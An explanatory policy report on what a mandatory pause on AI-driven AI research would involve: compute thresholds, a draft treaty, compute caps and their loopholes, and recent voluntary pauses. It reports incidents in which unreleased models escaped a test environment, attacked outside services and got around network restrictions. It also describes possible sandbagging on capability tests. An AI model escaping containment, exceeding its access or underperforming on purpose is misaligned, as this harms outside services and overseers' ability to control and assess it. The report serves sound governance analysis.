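# What a mandatory pause on AI-driven AI research would require in practice

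## How AI systems are used to build AI, and what a pause would interrupt

A mandatory pause on AI-driven AI research is a legal order that would temporarily stop named activities. In this kind of research, AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI models. They write the code, run the experiments and, increasingly, choose between approaches. As of December 2026, no country has imposed such a pause.

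Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, have estimated that AI could do all of this work by 2028, according to the US think tank IFP. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. For now, the company uses each finished model as a tool for making the next one, and a pause would stop or limit that use.

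### One cycle of development

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a cleaner mix of data, or a way to do some calculation with less computing power. Researchers try each idea on small models, because a full-size trial would cost too much, and keep the changes that help. These go into pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns from broad data. Post-training then shapes its skills and behavior, often by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that score well. Testers measure what the model can do and look for dangerous behavior. Staff usually start using the model before its public release, which is the last step.

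AI agents are strongest at the experiments, since most of that work is programming. In 2023, Anthropic's staff copied short snippets of code from a chatbot. Agents there now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) pointed out in *Import AI 455* that AI systems increasingly write the tests and check the code as well. For pretraining, AI models write the programs that filter data and speed up the mathematical operations on the chips. On one long-running Anthropic task of this kind, making model training faster, the company's models now beat people given the same amount of time. In post-training and testing, developers use models to write practice tasks and grade answers.

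Coming up with ideas is the hard part of research to automate. Forecasters call the missing skill "research taste", which means knowing which experiments are worth running. There is less evidence of AI doing this part of the work, though IFP cites one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety in which models proposed and tested their own hypotheses over five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. Because automation is so uneven, the research group Epoch AI has split a frontier company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

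A legal order could break the cycle by forbidding the pretraining of a successor model, rationing the computing power for experiments, or barring a company from using its newest model in its own research while customers continue to use it.

### Where the computing power goes

All of these steps draw on one stock of chips. Some chips run finished models for customers (external inference), and a growing share run the company's own research agents (internal inference). The rest are used for final training runs and for experiments, including the many trial runs that never become products. Because the chips are largely interchangeable among these uses, a developer under a pause could use its research chips to serve customers instead of shutting down its data centers. Interchangeability also makes a pause hard to police, because running a research agent involves the same kind of calculation as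 answering a customer's query with a model.

The size of each share is mostly private. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell stock. Compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year was $8.945 billion, against revenue of $16.286 billion, but the expense is a single total for all uses. The evaluation group METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A lawmaker who wanted to cap research compute today would have no public baseline for setting the cap.

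### How far automation has gone

Counting code is the easiest way to measure researchers' productivity, but it is a poor measure. Kwa (2026) calculated that researchers who produce eight times as much code are more than twice as productive, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Kwa is a METR researcher but was giving a personal view, which some colleagues dispute.

The most detailed look inside a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were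 1.3 or 3 times.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, a limitation that Lorica (2026) also stressed in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

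Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling research effort. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the two growth rates add. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year and compute keeps that pace, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms, three times their old rate. Cotra's range is 2 to 3 times, which allows for uncertainty about AI's share.

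Better algorithms in turn take both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so a speedup of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates a labor gain of about ten times, because easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. Both figures are uncertain, since Cotra's depends on an assumed formula and the staff's on people judging their own productivity.

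Agents do far worse when they work alone on an open-ended question. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with checkable answers, so they are a weak guide to how close full automation is.

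The two rejections conflict with METR's finding less than they seem to, because METR measured how fast a company full of expert researchers moves when it has agents, while Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without expert researchers. METR itself reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

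Sources disagree about whether benchmarks show a recent speedup in AI progress. IFP noted that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent scores showed none. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could be read as showing one jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, and that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If so, a rule that requires public evidence will take effect late.

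Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the company meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator using the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In early November, Anthropic stated in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks the evidence shows it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's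 early warning threshold.

By contrast, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's AI research thresholds as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Any pause with a numerical trigger would lead to similar arguments over whether a model had reached it. Those arguments may get worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

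### The AI Futures model

Several published estimates of how much time a restriction would gain come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It uses computing power, human labor and the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete to simulate how automation feeds back into the speed of research. The first of its three stages ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. In the second, AI catches up in research taste, until a Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researcher and can run AI research without people. In the third, AI improves itself, along the way becoming Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The speed of this stage depends mainly on whether AI's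 research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability can take less time than the one before; otherwise, the process can stall until more chips arrive.

The group says that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR (2026) noted in February that one such parameter, for whether the task-length trend bends upward, could by itself move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other starting points in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, AI companies' revenue and the speedup AI gives to programmers.

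When METR's assessment came out, the forecasters took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given that level less than a 4% chance for November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but gives the researcher milestone somewhat less than even odds of arriving in 2027. Because the model missed this badly three months after its last update, its other outputs, including its estimates of delay, should also have wide error bars.

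### Pausing, pacing and who wants which

A pause stops an activity, while pacing controls how fast capabilities advance and can leave every activity running. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 people signed. It asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

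IFP objected that the letter gives little justification for its claims and that "pacing" could mean almost anything. IFP's own version of pacing would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a developer crossed one, the rule would steer its chips and staff toward serving customers, building new applications or doing safety work. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. IFP also says that slowing down would reduce economic growth and delay cures.

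Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the term in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were the acceleration since the summer and a July incident in which a group of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. He thinks today's models can, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because its benefits are large. He prefers outside evaluators, safety standards and a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one.

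The AI Futures Project wants AI research paused as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that a pause would provide time and show China that the United States is serious, after which the two countries could negotiate a longer slowdown. If talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Much of the disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore considers an international deal necessary. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

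Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance with rules that established firms can afford and newcomers cannot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement and notes that the company will not slow down alone. A rule that bound every developer would hold back that plan, which weakens Sacks's charge, but it would also protect Anthropic from being overtaken while it waited, which supports the charge.

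## Halting the training of successor models

The most familiar proposal for a pause is a ban on training runs above a certain size. A frontier run needs thousands of specialized chips, so few organizations could break the rule, and the limit can be a single number. Most of the drafting work would be in defining what counts as a new model and what counts as a single run. Loose definitions would let a developer avoid the limit by presenting its next model as an update of the last one, or by spreading one run over several data centers.

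### A limit on computation or on capability

Lawmakers could limit what a model can do or how much computation goes into training it. A capability limit would address the danger more directly, but a ban has to apply before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) chose a computation limit for the draft treaty they set out in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, although they would prefer a capability limit. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction.

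Computation also has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can verify it afterward, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. But it tracks a model's real-world abilities only roughly, because abilities sometimes jump unexpectedly and fine-tuning can add more with little extra computation. The article therefore recommends using a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny. The exact threshold matters more in a ban, because a run slightly over it becomes illegal whether or not the model would be dangerous.

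Some treaty proposals use levels of risk instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one by Cass-Beggs and colleagues. Under this proposal, only an international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. Somebody would still have to decide when a model had reached either level, which could lead to disputes like the one over Anthropic's research threshold.

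### Calculating the size of a run

A dense language model uses all of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to process every token (a word or piece of a word). For a standard model of this kind, the total computation is approximately:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. This estimate ignores some smaller terms, which rarely matter when the limits under discussion differ by factors of ten.

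Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times the MIRI draft's main limit of 10²⁴. To comply, the developer could cut the training data to just under 2.4 trillion tokens, or keep the data and shrink the model to 11 billion parameters. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula must use the number of active parameters, and a law that used the total would overstate the computation several times over.

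Number formats need a rule as well, because chips run faster when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues count the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve its official total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreement

The MIRI draft is a treaty led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI chose a treaty because it thinks that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

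| Computation in one run | Rule | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Models of this size have so far appeared harmless, and hobbyists would not exceed it by accident |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring | Lets the treaty's technical body follow any progress in algorithms that happens despite the treaty |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Below the level the authors expect to be dangerous, with some room for better algorithms |
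| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | Nobody can recall open-weight models, but a treaty can prevent large changes to them |

Frontier models already exceeded the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. For precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced navies to scrap dozens of existing warships. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

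For a training run in the middle band, a developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods from an approved list. If monitoring found worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause partway through, which would partly make up for the lack of a capability test before training. The technical body could also authorize larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Anyone who trained beyond the limits without authorization would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an enforcer would not have to prove intent.

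The rest of the treaty supports these limits. Owners would have 120 days to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check their use. A separate article restricts research on better training methods. The United States and China would run the governing council by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the computation limits at once, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist and propose building up to it in stages.

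Other proposals set different compute thresholds. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Bilge would move all development above 10²³ FLOP into a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times MIRI's limit. Miotti and Wasil would reserve models above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium.

Any fixed limit on training computation allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods of August 2025. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which they place near the frontier of its time, took roughly that much. The buffer they wanted has therefore probably gone already, and a treaty signed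 now would need a lower limit to be equally cautious. A government that wanted only to stop successors to today's best models could set a much higher limit, but it would also have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

### What counts as training

There is no agreed way to add up training computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. A ban that counted only this run would leave out post-training. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

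Continued training of an old model is harder to regulate, because a developer could keep improving it without ever starting a "new" one. The draft treats all further training of models that predate the treaty as post-training, which has the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. By the formula above, that limit allows about 240 billion more tokens for a dense model with 70 billion parameters, but only about 17 billion for one with a trillion. The rule is therefore strictest for the largest models, which probably suits the purpose of a pause. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a separate regulated model only above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 300 times the MIRI figure.

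The draft's articles on definitions and training apply these limits to each run separately and give no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. Ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10²² FLOP each would all be under the limit, even though their total is nine times the limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later rounds, but the text would be clearer if it required a running total of training compute for each model's weights.

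The EU's AI Act counts training computation cumulatively, including the computation used to generate synthetic training data. This matters most for distillation. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them. Training the smaller model takes 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the MIRI limit. Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting both puts the project well over the limit.

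Model merging is a smaller gap. A developer can average the weights of several trained models with almost no computation, and the result sometimes combines their strengths. Simple averaging involves no search or learning, so the MIRI definition probably does not cover it. A law could assign the merged model the combined training computation of the original models.

A more obvious way around a limit is to split a run across sites, so the draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred such clusters could in theory do the larger run in a week, though slow connections between sites would make it take longer. The draft therefore counts chips that work together over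 a network as one cluster, even if they are at different sites, and bars owners from rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

The draft makes no exception for runs already under way. A country that finds a run over the limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. A half-trained model would presumably count as an existing one, so its owner could add at most 10²³ FLOP of training. Halting is technically easy because developers save checkpoints and can restart from the latest one. Letting existing runs finish would be less disruptive, but it would reward any company that rushed to start one before the deadline.

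### Anthropic's six-week delay

The nearest real case is a voluntary delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision (passage reposted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

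During the delay, customers kept access to the current models, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and Anthropic continued its research and development. It also began moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now spend the time and chips on post-training, a possibility consistent with the announcement.

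The AI Futures Project's simulation suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but doesn't explain in detail why the effect is so small. The most likely reason is that staff can keep testing ideas on small models during the delay and use what they learn in the January run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six more weeks of research increase the effective compute of the same chips by about 14%. The January model would then be better than the November version would have been, which makes up for much of the delay.

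Anthropic does lose six weeks of the new model's help with its research, but this loss might be small. If the new model would have made research 6% faster than the current one does, six weeks without it would set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The 6% is only an illustration, and the loss would be greater if the new model were a much larger step forward.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes what Anthropic risks against its competitors. The company wanted time for security and alignment work, and the figure of two or three days is a poor measure of that. But a law that copied the delay would not delay dangerous capabilities by six weeks.

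### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped more kinds of work than Anthropic did, but for shorter periods and in response to incidents. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller training runs and tests continued. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

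The second OpenAI pause went further. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and on September 25 it announced that it had paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report, which said the paused work would resume only after the fix was confirmed and the system was attacked again to look for other weaknesses. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, and that OpenAI would start a new run rather than resume the affected one.

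For AI-driven research, the September restriction on tools may matter more than the stop to training. A research agent can do little research if it cannot run code or operate other software, so OpenAI's order stopped its best models from doing much of this work as well as from learning. A standard training ban would only stop them from learning. In both cases, OpenAI alone decided what to stop and when to start again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

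### What a training ban misses

A well-drafted ban would cover the largest and most visible step in making a successor, as well as large reinforcement learning runs. Companies could not build a much larger base model, so their research agents would stay closer to today's level and speed up the next round of research less.

Under the MIRI training limits alone, small experiments would continue. A developer could do a thousand runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP without reporting any of them, using nine times the computation of the largest legal run in total. Such experiments produce algorithmic advances that make the limit less effective by reducing the computation needed for a given result. These advances sometimes come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two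 years of average progress. Their treaty therefore restricts research as well as training. Without such a restriction, a company could save up its discoveries and use them all in the first run after the ban. It could also spend the ban using existing models to write and filter the training data for that run.

Existing models can improve without further training. Developers can let a model reason for longer before it answers, give it better tools, or have many copies divide up a task. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws based on the scale of pretraining miss gains from longer reasoning. MIRI's definition of training also excludes prompting and other methods that do not change a model's parameters.

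A training ban would leave existing models free to work on new AI methods, and this gap is wider now than when MIRI published its draft. If METR is right, those models have already helped Anthropic roughly double its pace. Scher and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2025 and wanted a halt before anyone had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI development. After that, a government would have to control how companies run their models as well as how they train them. Their draft concentrates on training, and they warned that controls on running models would be more invasive.

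## Capping the computing power spent on AI research

A cap on research compute would limit how much of its computing power a developer could spend on improving models, whatever the method. It would therefore cover the small experiments and research agents that a training ban does not. The developer could decide how to use its allowance and could keep using the rest of its chips to serve customers.

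The best-known version of the cap is in *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote it in about a week in August 2026, after the employees' open letter, and does not consider any of its proposals polished.

### The August 2026 options

The simplest option is a full pause, in which companies may use their compute only for external inference (running models for customers). All other chips must stand idle, so training, experiments and internal research agents stop. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order this with almost no preparation. It sees the pause as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready.

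A milder option would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving about 5% for everything else. Because of the publication requirement, a company that did capabilities work in the safety share would have to give the results to its competitors. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5% and raise it once the work was producing safety progress without much capability progress. The government would measure the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

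The other two options are to keep the newest models out of AI research instead of using the minimums, and eventually to cap the risk each company may create per month.

### A worked example

No developer has published how it actually divides its compute, but *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown. Of every 100 units, 64 go to capabilities research, 19 serve customers, and another 2 serve customers whose traffic the company later trains on. Another 4 run classifiers that detect misuse, 4 go to research with little effect on capabilities, and 7 are idle. The paper does not divide the 64 further. Suppose 32 run experiments, 16 run research agents, and 16 do large training runs.

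| Use of compute | Before | Training ban | 70/25/5 rule | 100% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, including misuse classifiers | 25 | 25 | 65 | 93 |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 4 | 4 | 23 | 0 |
| Experiments | 32 | 43 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Research agents | 16 | 21 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Large training runs | 16 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Under the training ban, the developer moves its 16 training units into experiments and agents, so it still spends 64 units on capabilities research. Under the 70/25/5 rule, it has less than 5, about a fourteenth of what it had before. A large training run that took three months on 16 units would take more than ten months, even if the developer gave it the whole allowance. The 100% rule removes all computing power for research, including the 4 units that were not improving capabilities. The AI Futures Project would like to keep some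 safety research going during a full pause but expects this would make the rule harder to enforce.

The percentages in the table apply to the 93 units in use. If they applied to all 100, the two minimums and the idle chips would add up to 102, and the developer could not comply. A law would therefore have to specify whether idle chips count toward the total, and whether running misuse classifiers counts as serving customers.

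### How much slower research would be

The AI Futures Project tested the 70/25/5 rule in its simulation, starting when companies reach the Automated Coder milestone. It assumed that companies spent the 5% on capabilities research and that their safety research advanced capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. Under these assumptions, the rule works like a 90% minimum for external inference. Most of the extra time came at fairly low capability levels. The group would prefer to gain that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI systems could help with safety research.

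In November, Larsen and Dean estimated that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the stage when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call the estimate rough. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use that time to set up a more durable policy, such as an international agreement.

A simple formula shows why research slows by less than the cut in compute might suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

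software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In the example, the 70/25/5 rule leaves 4.65 units for capabilities research, or about 9.3 with the assumed spillover from safety work, which is about 15% of the original 64. If labor stayed the same, progress would continue at 0.15^0.45, or about 42% of its old speed. But labor includes the work of AI agents as well as people, and the agents run on the same chips, so the cap would reduce labor too. If labor fell as much as compute did, progress would drop to 15% of its old speed. A laboratory that relies heavily on agents would be closer to the lower figure, so the cap should become more effective as AI does more of the research.

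Tadepalli also thinks METR overestimated AI's contribution to Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Once he counts that extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. This lower share would strengthen the case for a cap, but he infers it from incentives.

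There is also evidence that developing good ideas takes little computing power. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the total computation and hardware speed used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. However, among innovations that used significant resources, requirements doubled every year, so a cap might slow innovation more now than in the past. Even so, 5% of a frontier developer's chips is a large research budget by most standards, and a company with less compute would probably choose its experiments more carefully.

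### Loopholes and possible fixes

A developer that expected a pause could use its chips to generate training data beforehand and train on it afterward. The AI Futures Project lists this among the biggest weaknesses of the 100% rule and gives no specific remedy. One option would be to count the computation used to generate the data toward any later training run that uses it, as EU law does, but this would help only if some limit on training outlasts the pause. Starting the pause soon after announcing it would also leave less time to stockpile data.

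A developer could still get training data from its customers during the pause. For example, an outside firm could pay for access to the developer's model, have it write and grade millions of practice answers, and sell the answers back to the developer. All of that computation would count as external inference. The developer could also save its customers' ordinary conversations for later training. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Larsen and Dean would count customer traffic as capabilities compute if the company trains on it, so their split lists those 2 units separately.

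A developer could also get around a compute cap by paying to use a competitor's model as a research agent, because the seller would record the work as service to a customer. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes the same tactic as a way around waiting periods. A rule therefore has to cover the AI services that a developer buys as well as the chips it runs.

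Even under these measures, engineers could find ways to run models more efficiently without using much compute in the process, and the AI Futures Project expects such work to continue even during a full pause. If they halved the compute needed to run a model, agents limited to a 5% share of compute could do twice as much work. Regulators could respond by reducing the share when measured capabilities rise too fast, but companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks, which would bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs of such training.

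Growth in total compute is easier to deal with. Under a percentage cap, the compute allowed for research rises when a developer installs more chips. If its total compute tripled each year, the 4.65 units in the example would grow to more than the original 64 in less than two and a half years. A fixed limit would prevent this. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting research to zero or to 10% of what a company spends on compute at the end of 2026. A limit in dollars would still loosen as chips got cheaper, so hours on a standard chip would be a better unit.

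Companies would also have a reason to relabel their research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Their own definition leaves out customer access, narrow product development and narrow safety work. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, but they are willing to ignore anything that uses very little compute. Ignoring such work makes the rule easier to apply, but it leaves the engineers' efficiency work outside the cap.

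### Layered caps

Regulators could also combine a hard cap on a developer's total research compute with a progressive tax on research compute below the cap. A separate limit on the size of any single training run would serve as a backstop in case a company evaded the cap. Regulators could adjust all three as evidence came in.

The hard caps are for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as a misaligned model or catastrophic misuse. The tax is for harms that grow gradually with capabilities and that society needs time to adapt to. Suppose the hard cap is 20 units of compute, the first 5 are untaxed, and each further unit is taxed at 100% of its price. A developer would use the taxed units only for research it expected to be worth at least twice the price of the compute. A very well-funded company might pay the tax, so the hard cap would still be needed.

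Part of the case for layered caps is that blunter measures have faults. Lifland warns that companies would save up discoveries during a ban on training runs, creating a "software overhang", and that China could steal these discoveries in the meantime. A moratorium on new data centers would hold back services for customers as well as research, and it would not limit the use of chips that companies already have. Both measures would also be equally strict at every level of AI capability. Supporters of layered caps want progress to be slowest when extra time would reduce risk the most, so they need limits that regulators can tighten and loosen.

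The design addresses unemployment separately, with a tax on deploying powerful AI systems, because job losses depend more on how widely companies use AI than on how much research they do. The tax conflicts with the 70/25/5 rule, which in the example raises the compute for customers from 25 units to 65. That increase would probably make AI services cheaper and could speed up the replacement of workers.

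### Moving resources away from dangerous research

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes incentives to move chips and staff away from dangerous kinds of automated research, but not from research in general, once a company crosses a threshold for that kind of work. The company could use the freed resources to serve customers or to support safety research and society's defenses, such as cybersecurity.

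Much of the compute would go where the AI Futures Project wants it. Fist and colleagues want near-term measures that would be useful even if the risks are small and would not disadvantage careful companies. They also worry that without preparation, a public backlash could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centers. For now they recommend preparatory work, including federal guidelines on managing rapid capability gains and an annual budget of at least $84 million for CAISI, the government's AI testing center.

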